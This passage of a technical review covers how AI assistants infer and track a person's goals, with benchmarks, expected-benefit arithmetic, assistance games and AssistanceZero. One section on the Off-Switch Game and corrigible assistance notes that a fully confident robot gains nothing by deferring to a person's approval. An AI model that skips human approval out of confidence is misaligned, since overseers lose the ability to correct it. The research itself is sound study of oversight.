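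Much of the loss from changing intent remained even with all three additions. Without silent changes, the agent with these additions scored 62.7, 86.4 and 63.1 on the three sets of tasks. With silent changes, its scores fell by 4.7, 15.0 and 3.7 points. The agent that asked questions but kept no record lost 7.7, 19.3 and 7.2 points.

A record can't reflect a change that the assistant has no evidence of. In the retail tasks, when the agent without a record failed after a change that affected the right answer, 72% of its final answers would have been correct before the change. The agent with all three additions failed less often, but the share was similar, at 74%. In the kitchen, the record would list six people until something contradicted it, even if two guests had cancelled by telephone.

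These simulated users are deliberately difficult, but a mismatch between request and intent is also common in practice. The researchers analysed 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% had some mismatch. The mismatched sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings on average.

### Inferring intent from a screen

An assistant that watches a person's screen can try to infer what they want before they ask. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 recordings of phone and desktop use, averaging about 32 screenshots each. For example, a person might chat with a friend about a weekend meal, read some course notes and return to the chat. The assistant should suggest booking the restaurant, adding the meal to the calendar and summarising the notes. Each recording comes with three alternative profiles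 of the person, because one person browsing homes might want to buy a luxury flat and another to rent a cheap room. All the recordings include irrelevant screens, and the assistant should suggest nothing for those that contain only irrelevant screens.

Three people labelled each recording independently, and the benchmark includes only the intents that at least two of them named. A correct answer is therefore one that observers would agree on, which may differ from what the person wanted. For example, someone who chats about a restaurant may not intend to go there.

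Chai and colleagues tested four models with and without a framework that maintains a list of the person's intents. At each screenshot, the model can add an intent, update one, return to an earlier one or do nothing. It can also delete intents that the person seems to have abandoned. The booking can therefore stay on the list while the person reads their notes. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a model misses intents or makes wrong suggestions. It also gives the average number of suggestions for recordings that called for none, calculated from the benchmark's false-alarm score.

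| | F1, no list | F1, with list | False suggestions, no list | False suggestions, with list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 45% | 57% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 55% | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47% | 50% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Seed-1.8 | 48% | 56% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

People given the same task scored 94% and made about one false suggestion for every 25 empty recordings. On an overall score combining both measures, the best model, Seed-1.8, got 28 out of 100, compared with 90 for people. The list improved F1 for every model, but part of the gain may come from querying the model at every screenshot instead of only at the end of each batch of ten.

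The models typically erred by inferring an intent from idle browsing. Removing the irrelevant screens raised the share of GPT-5.2's suggestions that were correct from 51% to 92%, while the share of true intents it found stayed at about 84%.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used intention labels written by the people being recorded. A phone manufacturer recorded 90 volunteers for two months in 2024, and the volunteers typed a short statement of what they had been doing when they switched apps. This produced about 13,000 real intentions, such as ordering a Starbucks latte without ice. The researchers used language models to generate about 59,000 more for training, but tested only on real ones. Their assistant reads descriptions of a person's taps, swipes and typing, divides them into stretches that each serve one intention, describes each intention and predicts the next one.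 ProAgentBench studies when to offer help on a desktop computer.

The best general-purpose model in this test, Gemini-1.5-Pro, found 69% of the stretches. After training on the benchmark, two small models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, found all of them. But the trained DeepSeek-7B's descriptions had an average similarity of only 0.50 to the people's own statements, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. App switches often mark the boundaries between intentions, so a model can learn to find them without understanding what the person was doing.

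The researchers examined 100 cases with correct boundaries. Most of the poor descriptions were too general or left out details, such as "order a coffee" for the iceless latte. Such a description is correct at a higher level of a goal hierarchy. It would be enough for an assistant that offers to open the coffee app, but not for one that places the order.

Predicting the next intention was harder. The trained Llama-3.1-8B chose the right category, out of about 120, 54% of the time, and the best general-purpose model, Qwen-max, did so 48.5% of the time. When a system also had to carry out the predicted intention, it succeeded at best 22.7% of the time, or 47.6% when it was given the true intention. The general-purpose models in this comparison, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by the time the paper appeared, so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would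 perform.

These predictions were much more accurate when the model worked from written interpretations of past actions. The trained Qwen-2.5-7B chose the right category 50% of the time from a list of earlier intentions, but only 8.5% of the time from descriptions of the actions themselves. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in Coco, a desktop assistant that notes what the person is doing and their likely immediate goal before deciding whether to offer help. With Qwen-3.5-9B and a prompt that adapted to each simulated user, Coco's F1 for offering help at the right moments was 0.48. This fell to 0.39 without its accumulated notes, and to 0.30 when it decided without writing anything down. The notes helped less with other models, and in one case the version that wrote nothing did slightly better.

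A record of someone's screen activity can expose private messages and habits. Coco's observer can run entirely on the person's computer, and Shao and colleagues recommend letting people inspect, correct and reset what it has learned.

### Showing people the goals

If the person can see the record, they can correct it. Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OnGoal*, built a chat interface that lists the goals the system has inferred. They define a goal as a question, request, offer or suggestion, so "make it vegan" counts, but so does "why did you add nuts?" A separate copy of GPT-4o, independent of the model that the person is chatting with, maintains the list in three steps:

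1. **Infer.** It extracts goals from the person's latest message.
2. **Merge.** It compares them with the existing list and combines similar goals, replaces outdated ones or keeps them separate.
3. **Evaluate.** It decides whether the assistant's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal, with an explanation and supporting phrases from the reply.

The interface marks each goal in green, red or yellow below the reply. If the cook asks for a vegan salad and the recipe contains feta, the vegan goal should turn red. A timeline shows when goals merged or disappeared, which would help the cook notice if the system had dropped the vegan requirement along with the soup. The cook could also lock that goal to stop the system from merging it, mark a goal as complete, or restore one that the system had merged by mistake.

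Twenty people tried to write an article for two fictional bosses with conflicting demands, such as informal language for one and formal for the other. Half used OnGoal and half used a plain version that listed the goals without evaluating them. Those who used OnGoal spent less time and effort achieving their goals. They read less of the chat, spent more time reviewing their goals, and tried new ways of prompting when the model misunderstood them.

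This study is good evidence for showing people how well each reply meets their goals. It doesn't test whether the system can follow goals that change, because Coscia and colleagues entered the six main goals in advance, locked them and turned off the controls for editing goals. GPT-4o can also misjudge a reply, which is why the explanations and quoted phrases matter.

### Choosing between context, a record and probabilities

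The three ways of keeping track of a person's goal suit different situations.

| | Implicit context | Written record | Probability model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the assistant keeps | The transcript or screenshots | Current, open and withdrawn requirements | A probability for each candidate goal |
| When the goal changes | The model has to notice from the context | The model rewrites an entry | New evidence shifts the belief |
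| How it represents doubt | Only in the model's wording | As an open question | As a number |
| What the designer supplies | A prompt | Instructions for updating the record | Candidate goals, priors and likelihoods |
| Typical failure | An old requirement lingers | An outdated entry looks settled | A bad likelihood makes a wrong goal look certain |

Implicit context is often enough for a short conversation about one task. GPT 5.5 lost little performance in maths and database work when people only added or corrected details. A written record is more useful when people switch between tasks or return to old ones, and when mistakes are serious enough to justify the extra model calls. It is also the easiest of the three for an ordinary user to check.

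An explicit probability model works best when there are few candidate goals and the evidence is mostly behaviour, as when a cook reaches for the pot without speaking. Its advantage is less clear in open-ended conversation. Zhang and colleagues also tested BED-LLM, which tracks uncertainty over possible interpretations and asks the question predicted to be most informative. It scored 56.0, 70.2 and 59.0 on the three sets of tasks, about the same as Memory Ledger. Belief Graph, which tracks uncertainty about each part of the request, scored 45.6 on shopping, worse than asking no questions.

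An assistant can also combine a record with probabilities, writing down what the cook has said, such as "vegan", and keeping probabilities for what it has only inferred, such as which dish the chopped vegetables are for. It can note when the cook last confirmed each entry. If the number of guests has a 5% chance of changing at each turn, there is only about a 60% chance that it has stayed the same for ten turns. An assistant about to order the ingredients should check the number first, but one that is only suggesting recipes can check later.

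## Deciding whether to help, wait or ask

An assistant that estimates a 70% chance that the cook is making soup still has to decide what to do. The decision depends on how likely each goal is and on how much each action would help or harm the cook under that goal.

### Working out the expected benefit

An action's expected benefit is the average of its benefits under the different goals, weighted by the belief:

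expected benefit of an action = the sum, over every goal g, of P(g) × (the steps the action saves the person if their goal is g)

Suppose the cook wants either soup or salad. If the assistant starts the right dish, it saves the cook 6 steps for soup or 4 for salad. If it starts the wrong one, the cook needs 10 extra steps to clear up and replace ingredients. The assistant can also ask first, which takes the cook 1 step, and then start the right dish.

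| Option | Cook wants soup | Cook wants salad | Expected benefit at 70% soup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start the soup | +6 | −10 | 1.2 |
| Start the salad | −10 | +4 | −5.8 |
| Ask, then start the right dish | +5 | +3 | 4.4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best here. If the cook wants salad, starting the soup without asking loses 10 steps and misses the chance to save 4, a difference of 14. Asking therefore stays best until the chance of salad falls below 1 in 14, which means the probability of soup is above about 93%.

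If the cook is on the phone, a question might cost 5 steps instead of 1. This changes the best option at many levels of belief:

| Best option | Question costs 1 step | Question costs 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the salad | Soup below 6% | Soup below 29% |
| Wait | Never | 29% to 50% |
| Ask | 6% to 93% | 50% to 64% |
| Start the soup | Above 93% | Above 64% |

In this example, a question that costs more than 5.25 steps is never worth asking.

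The calculation assumes the assistant always understands the answer. If it mishears one answer in ten, the expected benefit of asking at 70% falls from 4.4 to 2.9, which is still the highest.

The calculation also gives waiting a value of zero, which is right only if the assistant never gets another chance to help. If the cook's next action will reveal the dish and the delay loses half a step, waiting is worth 4.9, more than asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, calls this the option value of waiting.

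### Why one threshold doesn't suit every action

Without the option to ask, the rule reduces to a threshold. Helping beats waiting when the probability of the goal is above

p* = (cost of wrong help) ÷ (cost of wrong help + benefit of right help)

For starting the soup, p* is 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5%. Moving a saucepan within reach might save 6 steps, or add 1 if the cook has to put it back, so p* is only 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%. An assistant that requires 90% confidence for everything will miss many chances to give harmless help.

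In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived thresholds in this way for LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email software. LookOut estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something in response to the email they have just opened. It does nothing if the probability is below the first threshold, asks the user if it is between the first and second, and opens the calendar and drafts an appointment if it is above the second. Users can set the thresholds directly instead of specifying costs and benefits.

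The thresholds should change with the situation. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help then does more harm, and fall when they are in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then matters more. Horvitz also recommends that a program do less when its inference is uncertain. If LookOut can't identify which day an email refers to, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and leaves the user to choose the day.

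### Committing to one goal or weighing them all

Many assistants wait until one goal passes a threshold and then help as if that goal were certain. Roboticists call this predict-then-act. Its weakness is that it ignores actions that would be useful under several goals. Suppose fetching a bowl saves the cook 2 steps for either dish:

| Option | 50% soup | 70% soup | 90% soup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
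| Fetch a bowl | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Start the soup | −2 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

If the assistant can't ask, fetching the bowl is the best option until the probability of soup reaches 75%. A predict-then-act assistant with a 90% threshold would do nothing during that time. Widely useful actions can also make the cook's next move more informative, as they did for the robot that Ghose and colleagues built to detect changes of goal.

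Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared the two approaches as people used a joystick to steer a robot arm holding a fork towards a bite of food. The predict-then-act robot took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. The other robot chose movements that reduced the expected remaining effort across all the possible bites. It could turn the fork to the right angle and approach the plate straight away, since every bite required this. People said this early help was the most useful because positioning the fork took them the longest.

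The robot that weighed every goal let people finish faster with less joystick use. People preferred it for the feeding task but had no clear preference in a simpler grasping task. An earlier study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), found that people gave a similar system mixed ratings because they finished sooner but had less control. Measuring expected benefit only in steps leaves out that loss of control.

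Committing to one goal has some advantages too. When a person and a robot worked on boxes for gift-wrapping, having the robot weigh every possible goal reduced idle time and collisions, but the results for total time were mixed. A robot that predicted the goal before acting could move faster once it had identified the goal with confidence, because it could then use a more highly optimised motion planner.

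### Help with a hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) sets out the general theory behind this approach. A first version appeared in 2007. In the model, a person and an assistant take turns to act. The assistant can see everything except the person's goal, and it can choose to do nothing. It tries to maximise total reward, which in a kitchen could mean minimising the number of actions the cook has to take.

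Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best strategy is intractable in general, even when every action has a predictable result. They therefore use an approximation:

value of an action = the sum, over every goal g, of P(g | observations) × Q(action, g)

Here Q is the value of taking the action now and then helping as well as possible, if the assistant knew the goal was g. The formula in effect assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after one step. It therefore leaves out the value of any information an action provides, so an assistant that relied on it alone would have no reason to ask questions. Fern and colleagues suggest that looking a few steps ahead would solve this, but they didn't test asking questions.

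They also proved a guarantee for cases where wrong offers do no harm and the person accepts any offer that suits their goal. At each step, the assistant considers the goals that the person's actions haven't ruled out, and makes the offer that suits the largest share of them, weighted by the prior. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely dishes, the cook would refuse at most three offers. The guarantee fails if a mistake by the cook rules out the true goal.

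The researchers tested the approximation in a simulated kitchen with 12 computer science students and eight recipes. The ingredients were on two shelves with doors, and only one door could be open at a time. The assistant could open doors, fetch ingredients, and mix and heat the contents of the bowl. It couldn't pour ingredients into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible.

One version of the assistant reduced the students' actions by an average of 64%, compared with the fewest they could have needed alone. A second version reduced them by 54%. The second version waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others. It calculated as if it could give perfect help from the next step onwards, which probably made the drawback of waiting seem small. The first version calculated as if each action were its last chance to help, so it acted sooner. This suggests that prompt help is worth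 some mistakes when the assistant can't do anything irreversible.

The students kept the same goal throughout each dish. Fern and colleagues, who list changes of intention as future work, also assume that the person ignores the assistant. That assumption is dropped in assistance games, where the person and the assistant share an objective that only the person knows.

### Keys, doors and subtasks

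Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, apply expected benefit to subtasks. In their simulation, an actor crosses a grid of rooms to reach one of several possible destinations. The doors are locked, and each needs a key of its own colour. A helper that doesn't know the destination can pick up keys and open doors. Picking up a key is one subtask and opening a door is another. The helper works as follows:

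1. **Estimate the actor's next subtask.** For each key or door, it calculates how many extra steps the actor has taken compared with the shortest route there. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−extra steps).
2. **Relate subtasks to goals.** It checks how many more subtasks each goal would require if the actor did this one next, compared with the shortest sequence for that goal. It converts the difference to a likelihood in the same way.
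3. **Calculate the belief.** The probability of a goal is the sum, over every possible next subtask, of P(goal | subtask) × P(subtask | behaviour).
4. **Calculate the payoffs.** For each subtask that the helper could do, it works out how many steps this would save the actor under each goal. Picking up a key saves nothing in itself, so the key gets the payoff of the door it opens.
5. **Act.** The helper takes one step towards the subtask with the highest expected payoff, then repeats the process.

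When the actor or the helper picks up a key or opens a door, the actor may change its route. The helper then recalculates the shortest routes and uses its current belief as the new prior.

In one example, the actor wants to reach a red square rather than a green one. Alone, it would need 17 steps to fetch a blue key, open a blue door and walk to the square. After the actor's first few steps, the helper's estimate of the probability that the red square is the goal rises from 50% to about 80%. Opening the blue door would save the actor 6 steps on the way to the red square. If it would save none on the way to the green one, the expected saving is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 steps. The helper fetches the key and opens the door, and the actor reaches the red square in 11 steps.

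As Shen and colleagues describe it, the rule counts only positive payoffs. It therefore doesn't subtract the harm the helper would do by acting on the wrong goal, for example by carrying off a key the actor needs. It also leaves out the helper's own effort and doesn't let the helper ask questions. In the soup example, a helper using a rule like this would start the soup at 70% without considering the 10 steps it would lose if it were wrong.

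The researchers tested five helpers on tasks with two to six possible goals. The actor needed an average of 40.0 steps alone.

| Helper | Average steps saved |
| --- | --- |
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 |
| Commits to a goal after six of the actor's actions | 9.9 |
| Uses payoffs but treats all goals as equally likely | 10.1 |
| Commits to a goal at a threshold | 12.0 |
| Updates its belief throughout | 13.7 |

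Even without goal recognition, choosing subtasks by their payoff saved 6.0 more steps than going to the nearest key and door. Adding goal recognition with continuous updating saved another 3.6 steps. Committing to a goal after six actions was slightly worse than not recognising the goal. The best helper saved steps in only 65% of the tasks.

The threshold method in this comparison committed to a goal unusually early and never switched. It committed as soon as a goal's probability was 5 percentage points above an equal share among the goals, which is 55% with two goals and about 22% with six. With two goals, it saved about as many steps as continuous updating (14.5 against 14.4), but it saved fewer with three or more. The result is good evidence against committing early and permanently. A helper with a higher threshold, or one that could switch goals, might have done better.

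Shen and colleagues then made the actor choose some of its actions at random. This table gives the average number of steps the actor took, so lower is better:

| Random actions | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No helper | 54.6 | 63.6 | 75.3 | 90.6 | 112.5 | 143.8 |
| Updates throughout | 40.8 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 57.7 | 65.4 | 76.2 |
| All goals equally likely | 44.4 | 49.7 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 78.3 |
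| Commits at a threshold | 42.5 | 51.3 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 87.1 |

The researchers write that their method did best at every noise level, but at 40% the threshold method did slightly better. That result is odd because the threshold method needed more steps at 30% noise than at 40%, so it may be due to chance or an error in the table. The advantage of recognising the goal shrank with noise, from 3.6 steps to 1.2 when a fifth of the actions were random. Random actions give the helper less evidence about the goal, but it can still see which doors would be useful.

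The actor was a program that had a fixed destination and otherwise always took the best route. The helper's belief does not allow for a change of goal, so it would probably respond slowly to a person who turned back halfway.

### What a question can achieve

In *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback*, Idrees, Yun and colleagues (2023) added questions to a recogniser based on a hierarchical task network. They designed it for people with cognitive impairments such as dementia, who may lose track of a task. In one scenario, a person making coffee goes to wash their hands but turns the tap on and off without using soap. The robot can wait or ask whether the person has just done a particular action. If the person says no, the robot suggests the next step.

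The robot gets a reward of 5 for asking when the person has made a mistake, −5 for asking when the person is doing the right thing or for asking about the wrong action, and 0 for waiting. Taken on its own, a question is therefore worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to catch a mistake, but the robot also plans ahead. It uses the answer to update its belief about the person's action, which changes its belief about the goal.

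The researchers ran 880 trials with simulated people whose goals were to wash their hands, make tea or make coffee in a kitchen, or to spell words with blocks. The robot asked 68% fewer questions than one that asked the right question at every step. With the noisiest sensors, it identified the goal about 1% more accurately than the same kind of recogniser without questions. It predicted the person's next action 4% more accurately in the kitchen and 2% more accurately with the blocks. The robot that asked at every step was more accurate still, by 3% for goals and 7% for actions.

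These are small gains for a robot that asked a question at nearly a third of all steps. It asked about as often when its sensors were 99% accurate as when they were 80% accurate, possibly because its reward depends on whether the person has made a mistake, not on how unsure the robot is about the goal. When people had several goals and the sensors were poor, the robot did slightly worse than the one that never asked, because it often asked about irrelevant actions. The study therefore doesn't show that questions are of little use in general, since a question about the goal itself could have been more informative.

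A good question is about the part of the goal that is still uncertain. In Ghose and colleagues' example of the quick Italian dinner, the robot fetches pasta without asking because pasta is already the likely choice. It then asks whether the person wants red or white sauce, and fetches a tomato when they say red.

A question is less useful if the person doesn't know the answer. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which of two dishes a cook is making. The cook may have decided, but the camera can't see which ingredients they took, in which case one question would settle the matter. Or the cook may still be choosing, and then it would be better to wait or to do something that suits both dishes. *Vision* (2026) proposes that assistants take the source of their uncertainty into account in this way. For example, an assistant could dim the lights automatically in a situation where it has often seen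 the person dim them, but in a situation it hasn't seen before, it should only suggest dimming them.

### Choosing the moment

An assistant can identify the right goal and still offer help at a bad time. Horvitz's studies of LookOut showed that people wanted more time to read longer emails before they accepted help with scheduling. LookOut therefore waits longer to offer help when the message is longer, and it can learn an individual user's pace.

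In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use a record of someone's computer activity to decide when to offer help. They collected more than 500 hours of real work, mostly from students, with screenshots every second. They treated help as needed when the person turned to an AI assistant, and compared those moments with similar ones when the person didn't. For each moment, the model saw the preceding five minutes and decided whether to offer help.

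| Model | Accuracy | Needed moments it found | Offers that were needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 96.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 93.4% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 81.1% | 60.8% |

Judging from the figures, about half of the test moments called for help, so a model that always offered it would score about 50%. All three models offered help too readily. Even DeepSeek-V3.2, the most accurate, would have interrupted at about 52% of the moments when the person hadn't sought help. It also identified the right type of help only 36.5% of the time.

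Training on real behaviour improved the timing. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 57.3% to 74.0% with 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% with the same number of examples written by a language model. Real people tended to seek help in bursts with long gaps between them, a pattern the artificial data didn't reproduce.

If 61% of offers are needed, as in the test, offering help is worthwhile when the harm of an unwanted offer is less than about one and a half times the benefit of a needed one. A small icon in the corner of the screen would probably meet this condition, but a spoken interruption might not. In ordinary work, people probably need help less than half the time, so a larger share of offers would be unwanted than in the test. The labels are also imperfect, because someone who opens a chatbot may not have wanted another program to interrupt them a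 moment earlier.

For such reasons, Tang, Cao and colleagues argue in their survey that an assistant's accuracy on recorded data doesn't predict how much it will benefit the people who use it. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding assistant that chose when to interject made people more productive than one that waited for requests. But people preferred it only when it limited its interjections and spaced them out. How much an interruption bothers people therefore depends partly on how many came before it. Designers can also make each interruption smaller. At every step, the system in *PASK* (2026) can stay silent, give quick help such as explaining a term, or search its memory of the user to provide fuller help.

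Some actions also need the person's permission, however beneficial they seem. Tang, Cao and colleagues recommend that an assistant keep a record of what the person has authorised, separate from its belief about what they want, and change that record only when the person explicitly gives or withdraws consent. An assistant may be 99% sure that the cook wants more stock, but if the cook hasn't authorised it to spend their money, it should ask before ordering any.

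## Training assistants that infer goals as part of their policy

In most of the assistants described so far, one component estimates the person's goal and another uses the estimate to choose what to do. A designer can instead train a single policy that maps everything the assistant has seen to its next action, and reward it for how well the shared work goes.

During training, a simulated cook has a goal, and the simulator uses that goal to score every action. The assistant's policy observes what the cook does but not the goal. Over thousands of simulated dinners, the policy scores better if it fetches stock for cooks who act as if they are making soup, and bowls for cooks who could be making several things. It learns to infer goals as part of choosing actions, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for when to help.

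### A shared reward that only the person knows

The formal setting for this kind of training is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game for two players with these parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of actions for the person, a_H, and another for the assistant, a_R
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
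- a set of possible reward parameters, θ, which only the person observes
- a reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The players try to maximise the expected value of

the sum, over every time step t, of γᵗ × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

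In the kitchen, θ could be the dish the cook wants. θ stays fixed throughout the game, so the standard definition doesn't cover a cook who switches from soup to salad.

The assistant's reward depends on θ, so it does better if it learns about θ. The person also has a reason to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that expects this behaviour would learn only that the person prefers paperclips. If it started with no idea how strong the preference was, it would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. But if the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own two items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's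 are worth 4.1 more.

Fern and colleagues' earlier model of assistance treats the person as part of the environment, so it cannot represent this kind of teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. A trained policy can therefore discard the details of the history if its internal state functions as a belief about θ.

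### When holding back pays

An assistance game can also reward the assistant for letting the person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it goes ahead. It has an incentive to wait if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is at least somewhat rational.

In the earlier example, starting the soup either saves 6 steps or wastes 10. If the assistant is 70% confident that the cook wants soup, acting at once saves an average of 1.2 steps. Waiting for the cook's approval saves an average of 4.2 if the cook always answers correctly, and it remains better as long as the cook answers wrongly less than 42% of the time. If the assistant is 95% confident, waiting is better only if the cook errs less than 8% of the time. If it is certain, it expects to gain nothing by waiting, even when it is wrong.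 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error.

How the assistant interprets the person's actions also matters. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which two blocks are already stacked and two remain. The person places one, then the robot places the other. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 20%.

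A robot that models the person as acting as if alone predicts that someone who wants A will always place a block at the side, and that someone who wants B will do so half the time. When the person places a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises to 33%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot completes B from the side. Whenever the robot's initial probability for B is above two-thirds, a person who wants A can't stop it from building B.

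Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the person has thought about how it will respond. Someone who wanted B would put their block on top, because that rules out A, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. They proved that this reasoning gives an optimal strategy whenever the person can signal their goal without choosing a worse move. But the person has to follow the convention. If someone who wants B starts at the side, which is just as good a first move, the robot will misplace a block. The researchers checked the method by calculation and didn't test it with people.

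### AssistanceZero

As in Fern and colleagues' model, finding the best strategy is intractable in general. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version. Their guarantee is based on about 63% of the best possible reward, and they proved that improving on that fraction is intractable. Experiments had mostly used small grids with around ten possible goals.

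*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. The goals are houses adapted from ones that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers estimate that there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person and the assistant share a score, which rises by a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly and falls by a point for a mistake.

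The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns directly from rewards, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also varied with the person's actions, so the assistant learned most clearly that building loses points. Even with a modified reward and an extra training signal, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

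AssistanceZero makes prediction a separate part of training. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. One neural network with a memory reads the session so far and produces four outputs: the assistant's next action, the total reward to expect from now on, the person's next action, and the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house. A search program uses them to plan:

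1. Pick a promising action for the assistant.
2. Draw a likely action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state and the reward, averaged over the predicted house.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a situation it hasn't explored, and use the network's estimate of the reward from there.
5. Update the value of each assistant action along the way, and start again.

The network then learns to choose the actions that the search favoured. It also learns to predict the real house and the person's real actions, which the simulator provides.

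The network predicts each position separately, so it never has to list whole houses. Considering only immediate reward, placing a block is worthwhile if the network gives that block a probability above 50%. This is the expected-benefit rule applied to one block.

The table shows results with a simulated person on houses that weren't in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
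| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference. The assistant then chooses actions without using its prediction of the house, so its policy must have learned to infer the goal. But when the network's memory was removed, the assistant contributed nothing.

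### Simulated and real builders

Training takes far more sessions than people could provide, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They compared eight models, using 18 recorded sessions from five people. The two that only maximised reward built much too fast, and one finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that imitated people predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, finishing about 9%. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which finished 26%. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with the other simulated people.

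They then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained to imitate an expert. The researchers trained the imitating assistant in stages similar to the early training of a chatbot. They first trained it to predict builders' actions without showing it the blueprint, then fine-tuned it on recordings of a human helper.

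People rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two, it would often break the rest.

The imitating assistant was a fairly weak baseline because it had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The study also kept the blueprint fixed, so when AssistanceZero responds to a correction, it revises its estimate of a house that hasn't changed. Its training never included a builder who decided halfway through to replace a pitched roof with a flat one.

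Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in a similar way. Task descriptions would serve as the hidden goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task. Because the score would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets up such a game, in which a language model plays the user and knows the user's intent.

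### Giving the policy an explicit belief

A trained policy can also take a belief as its input. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) does this in a maze where a simulated person and an assistant must visit nine places between them. Each visit is a subtask that either of them can do.

They model the person at two levels. At each step, the person usually takes the best action for their current subtask and otherwise moves at random. When they finish a subtask, they choose the next one partly by how easily they can reach it and partly at random. A Bayesian filter uses this model to calculate a probability for each of the nine subtasks. A neural network then receives these probabilities, both players' positions and a list of finished subtasks, and chooses the assistant's move.

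The person's intention can change during an episode, but only when they complete a subtask. In the model, they cannot turn back halfway, and the overall goal of visiting all nine places never changes.

The table shows the average reward for policies given different information about the person's current subtask. Each completed subtask adds 100 points and each step subtracts 2. The second policy treats the most likely subtask as certain.

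| Policy | No information | Inferred | True subtask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on beliefs | 773.4 | 775.2 | 776.1 |
| Treats the likeliest subtask as certain | 754.5 | 763.1 | 768.7 |

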